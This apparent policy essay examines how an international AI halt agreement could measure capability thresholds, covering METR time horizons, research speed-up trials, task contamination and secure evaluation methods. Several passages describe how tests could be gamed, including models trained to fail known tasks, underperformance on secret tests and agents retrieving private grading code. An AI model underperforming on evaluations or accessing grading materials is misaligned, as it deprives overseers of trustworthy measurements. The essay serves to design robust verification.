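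The 50% horizons suggest less slowing. A rise from 23% to 46% success in seven months implies a doubling time of 2.8 to 4.6 months, a range that includes METR's 3.6 months. The records therefore support Naam's claim about how long real-work horizons are much better than the claim about how fast they grow.

Part of the difference in length comes from the conversion. Naam's addendum responds to the objection that ECI may be the wrong measure, and METR's November results partly support that objection. Another reply is that some delegated tasks are impossible, perhaps because the data is missing or the request makes no sense. If 15% are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With a slope of 0.6, this makes the 80% horizon ten times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.8 times shorter. Naam's choice of an 80% success rate therefore makes the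 comparison more sensitive to impossible tasks than a 50% rate would.

Naam considers a third objection, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That is much better than OpenAI's October figure, but nobody can convert it into a horizon without knowing the lengths of the tasks.

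The remaining gap may have more to do with whose time the companies count. On a handful of repairs, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as staff who knew the code. If OpenAI's hours refer to its own employees, a task that takes one of them 2.3 hours might take a newcomer 12 to 41, and the upper end is almost exactly METR's work week. This rough comparison suggests that the two horizons could describe similar abilities, one in employees' hours and the other in newcomers' hours.

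Staff also change what they delegate as AI improves. Suppose that in March half of the delegated tasks are easy and half are hard, and agents complete 40% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, so overall success is 23%. By October, agents complete 80% of the easy tasks and 35% of the hard ones, but staff have become more ambitious and three quarters of the tasks are hard. Overall success is 46%. With the March mixture it would have been 58%, so the records understate the improvement. Records can also overstate improvement if staff switch to tasks that suit AI agents, as some developers told METR (2026) they had done.

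The definition of success leaves more room for dispute. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's earlier figures needed at least one human intervention. Counting assisted successes, rather than only unassisted ones, would more than double the success rate for those tasks. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI also left uncertain outcomes out of its charts. If 46 of 100 tasks with clear outcomes succeeded and another 30 tasks had uncertain outcomes, the true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 58%.

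These records don't remove the need to estimate human times either, because OpenAI groups tasks by how long it expects a person to take. A company close to a threshold also controls almost everything about the records. It could lower its measured horizon without changing the model by encouraging staff to delegate harder tasks or step in sooner. Inspectors should still ask for the records, because a model that does much better at real work than on the secret tests may be underperforming on the tests.

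### Measuring the speed-up of research instead

If the danger is that AI will speed up AI research, the parties to an agreement could try to measure that speed-up directly. In METR's November pilot, the nearest thing to such a test, people using Claude Fable 5 were 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6.

A trial like this avoids the worst problem with baselines. If everyone in it is unusually slow, both groups take longer but the ratio between their times stays the same, provided the evaluator assigns people to the groups at random. The trial is also cheap and could be over in a few days. Forty people working eight hours each would cost $64,000 to $112,000 at the rates METR has offered specialists.

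However, this result compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, not with unaided work. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast, those using Fable 5 would be 3.6 times as fast as people without AI. A comparison group working without AI would solve this problem, but such groups are becoming hard to recruit. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's difficulties. In METR's first trial, using data from early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those most helped by AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too small. Some of those who took part ran several agents at once, so METR could no longer tell how long they had spent on each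 task.

An agreement could use one old model as a permanent reference instead. A model with a tenfold speed-up over Opus 4.6 would match its eight-hour result in 48 minutes. But a fixed optimisation problem eventually runs out of possible improvements, and the parties would then need a new problem.

The speed-up on one task is also little guide to the speed-up in research as a whole. If such work takes up half of a researcher's time, making it ten times as fast makes the researcher only 1.8 times as fast overall, because the other half takes as long as before. People may also do more of the work that AI has sped up. A researcher who can make charts ten times as fast might make ten times as many, most of them of little value. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR therefore distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on tasks they do now, and the change in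 the value of their work.

Counting output has the same weakness. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. The argument depends on the code being as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

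Asking people is no more reliable. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR expects the speed figure to overstate the gain in value, and doubts the size of both figures. METR (2026) also judged a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Employees would have an even stronger reason to give low answers if they knew their answers could halt their company's research.

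*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic as a whole company. METR spent 11 weeks examining computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and internal results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

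The estimate was far too uncertain to settle a dispute over a halt. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. If the threshold were twice the earlier pace, Anthropic could have been well below or well above it. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so a company-wide assessment still has the weaknesses of benchmarks.

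More access might narrow the range, but METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for Anthropic's own researchers. The assessment was also slow. If the best models' horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by more than 60% in 11 weeks. A company's pace of progress also rises only after its researchers start using a new model, whereas an evaluator can test the model's horizon before then.

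Research speed-up is therefore a poor replacement for human hours, but a trial on fixed tasks could work as a second trigger. Evaluators could run it alongside the horizon test, with several kinds of research task and a reference model that all parties can use. The agreement would require a halt if either result crossed its limit. A developer could then not avoid a halt just by showing that the human times were too long. The second trigger would also give governments some protection if a flat or steep stretch beyond 40 hours made the horizon a bad guide to what AI can do for researchers.

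## How can the tasks be kept out of training data and away from the model under test?

A horizon test, like a research trial on fixed problems, works only if the model has not been exposed to the tasks before. If a task, its solution or a close copy gets into the training data (contamination), the model may succeed from memory. A developer facing a halt could instead train its model to fail tasks that are already known.

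The developer wouldn't need to know many tasks to lower a model's measured horizon. With a slope of 1, a model with a true horizon of 60 hours passes 60% of 40-hour tasks. Suppose the suite has 36 of these tasks and the developer trains the model to fail six. The model then passes 60% of the other 30, which is 18 tasks or half the suite, so its measured horizon falls to 40 hours. Training it to fail a seventh lowers the measured horizon to 37 hours, below a threshold of one 40-hour week.

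### How a task gets out

The simplest way for tasks to get into training data is publication. By METR's count, the public 15% of TH1.1 consists of one of the 66 tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench problems. Their solutions are public too, and each listing asks developers not to train on it. Witkin reports that about 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection (64) have public solutions, and concludes that these are "almost certainly" in the training data of leading models. That conclusion is a guess, though a reasonable one for anything on the open web. It is also unclear how many of the 64 were in METR's original suite.

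Tasks can also leak through the company that runs the model. When an evaluator tests a model over the internet, the company's servers receive the instructions, every file the model opens and the output of every command. Six runs on each of 36 tasks would leave 216 records in the company's logs, including a working solution to every task the model completed. If the company later trains on those logs, the tasks become training data, even if nobody intended it.

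The people who baseline a task can also leak it. With half of all attempts failing, a month-long task needs about six baseliners, each of whom spends weeks learning it. Suppose each has a 2% chance of leaking it, perhaps by asking for help on a forum or adding the code to a public portfolio. The chance that at least one of the six does so is 11%, and a suite of 36 tasks would lose about four. A baseliner who secretly pastes the instructions into a chatbot also gives them to an AI company, and the evaluator can't undo that by throwing out the attempt.

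Attackers also target evaluators' own computers. In August 2026, METR (2026) described two security incidents. In March, attackers found a researcher's web application whose login check had silently failed. They stole a key for using public AI models and spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems while a bug in its transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished evaluation data. An outside security researcher reported the bug, and METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident.

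A transcript of a model attempting a secret task will usually contain the task's instructions, though METR did not mention tasks in its account. METR ranks such transcripts as less sensitive when the model is public. That makes sense for protecting AI companies' secrets, but an agreement would need a different ranking, because a transcript from an old public model reveals the task as fully as one from a new model.

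If the model has internet access during the test, it could also find a published solution or put the task online by uploading its work. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), AI agents retrieved private grading code in July 2026. Grading code and other private materials must therefore also be secured against the system being tested.

Finally, a model can train on a close copy of a task without seeing the original. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes how this can happen by accident when a developer trains on another model's output that resembles the test, or collects web discussions that reword its questions. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a 2024 finding that training on altered or partly hidden test items can raise scores almost as much as training on clean examples from the same field.

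A month-long task is more likely than a short benchmark question to leak in pieces, but one piece may be enough to spoil the task. For example, if the hard part of a project is finding an unusual design, a forum post that explains the design could save a model most of the work.

### Why a leaked long task does more damage

The table compares leaks of tasks of different lengths, for a model with a true horizon of one work month and a slope of 1. Replacing a task takes six baseline attempts at $200 to $350 an hour, as before.

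| Human time of the leaked task | Cost of new baselines | Chance of success before the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1,200 to $2,100 | 99% |
| 8 hours | $9,600 to $16,800 | 95% |
| 40 hours | $48,000 to $84,000 | 81% |
| 167 hours | $200,000 to $350,000 | 50% |
| 310 hours | $370,000 to $650,000 | 35% |

A leak can raise a model's chance of passing a month-long task from 50% to 100%, but it changes almost nothing for a one-hour task, which the model would have passed anyway. If one of ten month-long tasks leaks and the model performs as expected on the other nine, it passes 55% of them and its measured horizon rises from 167 hours to 204. That would trigger a halt about a month too early if horizons double every 3.6 months. With 36 tasks, the same leak raises the horizon only to 177 hours.

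Leaks do the most damage when they expose tasks the model would otherwise fail, because failures on long tasks keep its measured horizon down. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, depended heavily on five tasks it never completed.

The replacement also takes longer to make. An evaluator can write and time a new one-hour task within days, but a month-long one needs at least a month of baselines after someone has designed and tried it. Evaluators have had few spares. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a researcher who worked on METR's 2025 paper said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. A suite for an agreement would need spares, because a single leak could otherwise leave it short of month-long tasks for months.

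### Keeping the tasks secret

The basic defence is to keep tasks private, but accurate human times require more baselines, and each extra baseline reveals the task to another person. An evaluator can limit how much any one person could leak by giving each baseliner only one task. A supervised office would also stop baseliners from taking files home, although they would still remember what they did.

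The evaluating organisation should set some tasks aside for practice. METR uses a small "dev set" to adjust the software that connects a model to its tools, then measures the horizon on a separate test set. Without that division, staff could end up tuning the software to the tasks that produce the score. Month-long practice tasks would be expensive, but shorter ones would probably reveal most of the same faults in the software.

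METR also requires providers to keep no data from its private tasks, a policy it calls zero data retention. To test an open-source model, it has to find a hosting company that offers this and runs the model correctly. The arrangement is fairly safe when the hosting company has no stake in the result. It is much weaker when a developer hosts its own model, because the developer has the most to gain from reading the tasks and the evaluator can't see whether it deleted them. Even a company that deletes everything afterwards could recognise the test as it runs and substitute a weaker model.

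Marker strings, often called canary strings, protect against accidental training on the tasks. The evaluator puts the same long random string in every file of the suite. A developer preparing training data searches for that string and removes any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it was almost certainly trained on a marked file.

The filter fails if someone copies a task without the string, rewords it, or posts only the solution. It also works only if developers choose to use it, and a dishonest developer could search for the string to collect the tasks. An evaluator could give each baseliner and provider a different string, and would then know whose copy had leaked if one turned up on the web or in a model's output.

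To block internet access, the evaluator installs the software packages and documentation that a task needs on the test machine, then disconnects it. But if the model runs on its developer's servers, the test machine still needs a link to them, and everything the model reads travels over that link. Full isolation requires the model and the tasks to be in the same closed facility. The developer would then have to trust the facility with its model, which may be worth billions of dollars, and a rival state would have to accept that the secret tasks inside were fair.

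Single-use tasks would remove most of the remaining risk. The evaluator would retire each task after testing one model on it, so anything learned from that test would be useless in the next. But new baselines for 36 month-long tasks would cost $7.2 million to $12.6 million for every model tested. METR's results page gained seven models between February and May 2026, and new baselines for all seven would have cost $50 million to $88 million.

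Single-use tasks also make models harder to compare. An unusually easy set of 36 tasks helps both models if they both attempt it, but if they attempt different sets, one company may have to stop because its tasks happened to be easier than its competitor's. A better compromise would be to reuse most of the suite and add some unused tasks whenever a model is close to the threshold. The evaluator could then check whether the model does much better or worse on the reused tasks, which would suggest a leak.

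### Comparing public and private tasks

METR has compared models' performance on its public and private tasks. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10% when METR left out the public tasks, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR attributed the drop to the model's skill at optimisation, which is the subject of all five RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

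The results on individual tasks fit that explanation better than a general leak. Opus 4.5 failed at least some attempts at six of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 improved on five of them, four from RE-Bench and one that involves finding a formula to fit data. It still failed every attempt at the sixth, although the solution was public. This is only weak evidence, since a model can train on a solution and still be unable to use it.

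The comparison can't settle the question because the two groups differ in more than secrecy. All the RE-Bench problems are public, so a model that is good at optimisation looks the same as one that has seen the answers. An evaluator could avoid this by writing the whole suite first and then choosing at random which tasks to publish. Any large gap in scores between the published and unpublished tasks would probably come from exposure.

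Only a very large gap between the public and private success rates would be convincing, though. With ten public and 36 private tasks near the horizon, the difference has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so a model would have to do about 35 points better or worse on the public tasks before the evaluator could rule out chance with 95% confidence. Publishing ten month-long tasks would also use up baselines worth $2.0 million to $3.5 million. If a private task leaks, the comparison becomes less sensitive, because the private score rises too.

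### Can anyone detect contamination afterwards?

Researchers have tried to detect contamination from a model's behaviour, without access to its training data. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model given the beginning of a document correctly predicts the next word, or part of a word, first without help and then with extracts from similar documents placed in front. The extracts usually improve the predictions if the model has never seen the document, but tend to make them worse if it has memorised it. Predictions change at only about a tenth of the positions in a text, so the method concentrates on 16 where a change is likely.

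On 11 open models with known training data, the method scored a dataset the model had seen higher than one it hadn't about 95% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen datasets, it caught 89% of the seen ones. These are good results for a method that needs only the model's output.

The results are weaker for a single leaked task. The 95% figure comes from combining evidence from about 100 documents. When comparing single documents, in tests on seven models, the method scored a seen document higher than an unseen one only about 74% of the time. A month-long task with many files might provide more evidence than one ordinary document. But even if a task were as easy to check as a whole dataset, screening a suite of 36 tasks with one leak would produce about two false alarms for each real one.

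The method also worked poorly on the commercial models that an agreement would cover. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 usually replied as chatbots instead of continuing the text, which made the results unreliable. Results for two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6 showed no clear difference between older datasets the models had probably seen and new ones from 2026. Lau and colleagues expect the signal to weaken as models improve, because a strong model predicts much of the text correctly whether or not it has seen it. They also say that this kind of evidence can't prove that a developer used particular data.

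A more familiar test gives the model the first part of a problem and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this test gives false alarms, using seven open models and 60 recent competition problems. When the models saw 40 to 60% of a problem, none of them completed it exactly. When they saw 80%, they completed it exactly 8.6% of the time, because the missing part was often a stock phrase asking for the answer. The specification of a month-long task is much longer, so an evaluator could easily hide enough text to avoid such false alarms.

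Missed cases are the bigger problem. Anand cites earlier research in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 54.6% of the problems in a well-known maths benchmark. Two models built from the Qwen2.5-Math family showed almost no recall specific to those problems. They may have lost the ability to recite the problems while still benefiting from the contamination, but Anand does not claim to have proved this. Anand recommends treating a clean result as weak evidence.

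Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated models and tested ten detection methods on them. Several methods could tell seen questions from unseen ones about 73% of the time, and one that assumes access to the training data's distribution reached 89%. Further training made all ten less accurate, but the models' scores stayed inflated. In another scenario, almost all the methods did little better than guessing. A developer that wanted to hide contamination would therefore have a good chance of succeeding.

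Long tasks are especially likely to enter training in a form that is hard to detect. A task that leaks with its scoring code can be used directly for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and is rewarded for success. The model practises the task without needing to memorise any text. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that detection methods based on the probability a model assigns to a text become unreliable in this case. It proposes checking instead how much the model's range of responses has narrowed, which requires only the model's output.

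Inspectors who could search the training data itself would have much stronger evidence. They could look for marker strings and passages copied from the tasks, and use a language model to find reworded versions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes that last method as expensive and dependent on the model doing the search. It also warns that no single method covers every kind of contamination, so failing to detect any does not show that the training data was clean.

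The search would have to include the tasks and scoring programs used for reinforcement learning as well as ordinary text. It should take place in a closed facility, because inspectors who bring secret tasks to a developer's computers could cause the leak they are looking for. Tests of the model's output should also take place in a closed facility, because they could leak the tasks too. Lau and colleagues' method, for example, needs up to 3,200 requests to check 100 documents, and each request contains part of a document.

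Behavioural tests can give inspectors a reason to investigate, but they are wrong too often to justify a halt or clear a developer. If a result looks suspicious, the most useful next step is to write a few new tasks of the same type and length and test the model on those. This works whether the developer wanted a high score or a low one. Training a model to fail known tasks would not automatically make it fail new ones.

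### Practising for the test without a leak

A developer can also prepare a model for the test without seeing the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR published short descriptions of the HCAST tasks, sorted by length. Most of the tasks between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours long were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A developer could write similar problems, or pay a data company to write them, and train the model on them.

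The essay does not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. AI companies have commercial reasons to train on such work, and OpenAI has said it targets these skills in its Codex models. One of the researchers on METR's 2025 paper replied that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main reasons people overrate the measure. The faster progress that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics was also in areas that companies had chosen to improve.

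A model that trains on thousands of cybersecurity problems gets better at cybersecurity and can use the skill outside the test. Calling this kind of practice cheating would make little sense, because the label would also apply to most of the ways companies improve their models. But the model's score becomes misleading when people assume that it is equally good at work it has not practised. People could easily make that mistake if an agreement used a horizon on cybersecurity and programming tasks to judge whether AI could run its own research.

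New tasks can show how far a model's ability extends. A model that does well on the existing suite but badly on new tasks of the same types has probably memorised something from the suite. If it does well on both but badly on unfamiliar types of work, its skill is real but narrow. An evaluator could publish a broad list of the kinds of work the suite may cover and draw a few kinds at random for each evaluation. The developer would then know that the test was relevant, but not which kinds of work to train the model for.

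Under a halt agreement, developers may leave some skills out of training to lower a model's measured horizon. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six tasks of two to four hours because most were cybersecurity contests, and companies were then cautious about training models in that field. This explanation is only a suspicion, but suppose a developer deliberately left out a skill that a quarter of the 40-hour tasks require, and its model failed them all. If the model passed 60% of the rest, it would pass 45% overall, and its measured horizon would be 33 hours instead of 60.

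The best protection is to build the suite mainly from the work the agreement is meant to detect. If the concern is automated AI research, most of the long tasks should be AI research. A developer that trained a model for these tasks would be building the ability that should trigger a halt. If it avoided such training, its model would be less useful for research, unless it kept a better one for its own staff. Inspectors would therefore have to test the models a company uses internally as well as the ones it sells.

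## How could a rival state trust a test it is not allowed to see?

Under a halt agreement, a high score stops training. A government that reads the secret tasks can pass them to its own AI companies, which can then train their models to fail them. If the government can't see the tasks, it can't tell whether someone chose them to be unusually easy for its own models and unusually hard for everyone else's, and it would suspect that someone had.

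No current evaluator is neutral enough to avoid that suspicion. METR lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to models and free usage. It belongs to a US government consortium on AI safety, works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. A Chinese official could cite these ties as grounds for rejecting METR's results.

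A rival state would need proof that the tasks are fair, that the model tested is the one its developer declared, and that the evaluator computed the score honestly. Each claim needs separate proof, because a perfectly secure computer can correctly score a biased test, and even a fair test is useless if the developer submits a weaker model. Scher and Thiergart (2024) make a similar division in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where they regard making an evaluation secure as mostly a set of narrow technical problems and making it effective as a long-term scientific problem.

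### The FrontierMath dispute

A dispute in January 2025 showed how undisclosed access can damage trust in a test even when nobody proves cheating. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on it. Epoch disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but did not explain until January who owned the problems and who could see them.

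OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for all of them except a holdout set that Epoch was still finishing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement.

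OpenAI denied using the problems to guide o3's development. Epoch, replying to the complaint in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on them. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he added that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

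Epoch then withheld the solutions to 50 holdout problems from OpenAI, giving it only the problem statements. It also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. Epoch AI's *Support us* page now lists donations with dates and amounts, including $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

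These repairs were sensible for a public benchmark, but they would not be enough for a halt agreement. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, its scores on the 50 holdout problems and the other 250 would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before Epoch could rule out chance with 95% confidence. Also, a developer that wants its model to score low needs only the problem statements, not the solutions.

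A later test showed why a rival government would need separate proof of which model was tested. In April 2025, Epoch measured the public version of o3 at about 10%, while OpenAI had announced more than 25%. The gap is not evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. But a rival government would have had to take those explanations on trust.

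### Fingerprints of secret tasks

The simplest technical tool, a hash function, can prove that nobody changed the tasks after seeing the results. It turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.

Before the test, the evaluator puts a task's instructions, human time, scoring code and pass mark into one file, adds a long random string, and publishes the fingerprint of the result. After the test, the evaluator can release the file and the string, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the published one. Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) says that a commitment must prevent the evaluator from changing the contents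 later and that the fingerprint must reveal nothing about them. The random string provides the second property, because without it anyone who guessed a file's contents could confirm the guess.

A laptop can fingerprint the files of a month-long task in seconds, but releasing the task is expensive because the evaluator then has to replace it. To keep most of a suite of 36 month-long tasks secret, the evaluator could fingerprint each task separately and release only a random sample. If an author has rigged six of the 36, a sample of six tasks has a 70% chance of including at least one rigged task, and a sample of 12 has a 93% chance. New baselines for 12 replacement tasks would cost $2.4 million to $4.2 million. Fingerprints don't show whether a task is fair, so reviewers still have to read the released files and recognise a rigged task when they see one.

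*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) applies the same idea to answers. Experts publish their questions along with fingerprints of the correct answers, so a developer can check its model's answers without receiving the solutions. To discourage guessing, Bricman suggests computing the fingerprints with a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per attempt. Trying 100,000 candidate answers to one question would take a processor core 69 days. The method works for an answer like the name of a chemical, but not for a 16,000-line program, because no two programmers would write it identically. It also requires making the questions public, which a halt agreement has to avoid.

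### Running a private test on a private model

Some processors can run a program in an encrypted area of memory, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner can't read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and an outsider can check that signature before sending the chip any data.

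Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used this to test a private model on private questions:

1. The developer publishes a dummy version of the model, so that the evaluator can write the test without access to the real one.
2. One party starts an enclave on a rented computer, using software whose source code both can read.
3. Each party asks the chip for a signed fingerprint of that software and compares it with the fingerprint of a copy built independently from the source code.
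4. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. If either wants to hide part of its own code, the hidden part may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the overall results and shuts down, which destroys the keys to its memory.

The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. In one test the questions came from a private part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and in another they came from Singapore's AI safety institute. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time the technology had protected both a company's frontier-class model and another organisation's closed benchmark. A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used GPT-2 and five questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues,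 2025) ran 500 questions from each of three benchmarks on an eight-billion-parameter model, but its enclave had no graphics chip and produced fewer than two tokens a second.

Speed is no longer the main problem with confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a slowdown of about 3% for a 229-billion-parameter model on eight chips, although the slowdown was 30 to 40% with badly configured software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in a low figure. But *Confidential LLM Inference*, by Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) of ETH Zurich, found losses of 4 to 8% on H100 chips. Even at 8%, one of MirrorCode's 19-day runs would take about a day and a half longer.

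Long tasks with tools raise other difficulties. A model rebuilding a program writes and runs its own code, which nobody can approve in advance, so the machine it works on must also be inside the sealed area and cut off from the network. None of these demonstrations included such a machine. If the enclave releases only a score, reviewers outside cannot check the records for cheating, so that review would also have to happen inside. Scher and Thiergart suggest that human inspectors in a data centre trusted by both sides may work better for tests that change as they go along. A developer must not host the enclave, because the host can switch it off and could end a run that seemed to be going too well, then blame a fault.

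The harder problem is that both states would have to trust the companies that make the chips and run the cloud. According to Trask and colleagues, the protection holds unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together to break it. In their pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the secrecy of the questions depended on the chip makers. The leading makers of such chips are American, so China would have good reason to doubt them, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several kinds of hardware, so that each party can rely on the kind it trusts. They acknowledge that the secrets would leak if the security of any one kind were broken.

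Scher and Thiergart also warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and Asad and Grunseid measured speed but not security. Secure hardware is therefore nearly ready for use between a company and an evaluator that are on reasonable terms. Two rival states could use it as one layer of protection inside a guarded building, but it could not replace the guards.

Schnabl and colleagues' design helps show which model was tested. The chip signs a statement that links the score to a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A customer can later obtain proof that the model answering their questions has the same fingerprint. If a company keeps a model for its own researchers, no outside customers can check it, so inspectors would need access to the company's computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that some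 checks would miss AI systems that are not public, including those used for unsafe research.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a score is genuine without anyone having to trust a chip maker. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains that such a proof lets one party convince another that a claim is correct without revealing anything else about the hidden data. The claim might be that a model matching a published fingerprint passed 19 of the 36 tasks matching other published fingerprints.

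To produce the proof, a computer expresses every step of the model's calculation as equations. It then shows that it has numbers that satisfy all the equations, without revealing the numbers. Checking such a proof can take far less work than rerunning the model.

The published demonstrations are much smaller than a week-long task. *ZKTorch* (2025) proved the output of LLaMA-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) adapted the much larger DeepSeek-V3 but measured only some of its components. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, estimated the resources needed for models of up to 13 billion parameters processing 512 tokens. MirrorCode allows about 20 million times as many tokens in one attempt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) concluded that such proofs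 still required too many resources to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. A long task would also require proving the execution of every program the model ran.

Another obstacle is that whoever produces a zero-knowledge proof needs both the model and the tasks. A developer producing it would see the tasks, and an evaluator producing it would hold the model. The proof can keep both secret from the rival state, but a neutral party or an enclave still has to run the test.

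Smaller uses are more realistic. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a tool that proves someone calculated a simple text-comparison score correctly, without showing the model's answers. A similar proof might eventually cover a task's scoring code. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes how a developer could test whether a text was in a model's training data and prove the result without revealing the model. The developer needs the text to run that test, so it suits only tasks that the evaluator has already released.

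### Who writes, draws and watches

None of these tools shows that the tasks are fair. It is better for each model to attempt only tasks from the rival state and a neutral body than for each state to write half the tasks, because a state knows the answers to the tasks it writes. Suppose State A's best model has a true horizon of 60 hours and attempts 36 tasks of 40 hours each, half of them written by State A. If State A gives its 18 tasks to the developer, which trains the model to fail them, the model will pass none of those and 60% of the other 18. That is 30% of the suite, which gives a measured horizon of 17 hours. A state's knowledge of its own tasks can therefore distort the result more than the other state's bias.

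Drawing the tasks at random on the day of the test makes both leaks and rigged tasks less useful. The two states can make the draw themselves. Each chooses a secret number and publishes a cryptographic hash of it. Once both hashes are public, the states reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which tasks to use. Neither state can steer the result, because each commits to its number before learning the other's. The agreement must treat a refusal to reveal as a breach. Otherwise the state that reveals second could work out the result before revealing its own number and back out if it disliked the tasks drawn.

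A neutral body would hold the tasks, hire the baseliners and run the tests. Its staff could come mainly from countries without leading AI companies, though these countries have fewer people able to write and check week-long AI research tasks. Observers from both states could live near the developers and the test site. They would record the fingerprint of a model's weights at the company and confirm that the same model arrived for testing. They could also interview employees. Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and protection for whistleblowers feasible within a year, and these may be the best way to discover that a company has a stronger, undeclared model.

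AI safety institutes have already tested AI models together. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, launched an international network in November 2024. Some members ran the same tests on the same models and compared results, and in 2025 they extended this to AI agents. They found that small differences in method could change a result. That experience would help a neutral body write its procedures. But China was not a founding member, and every participant wanted the exercises to work, so the exercises give little evidence about how joint testing between rivals would go.

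### Testing the laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also has to persuade hostile governments to accept technical results. It relies on laboratories in its member states, including some run by armed forces, and tests them regularly.

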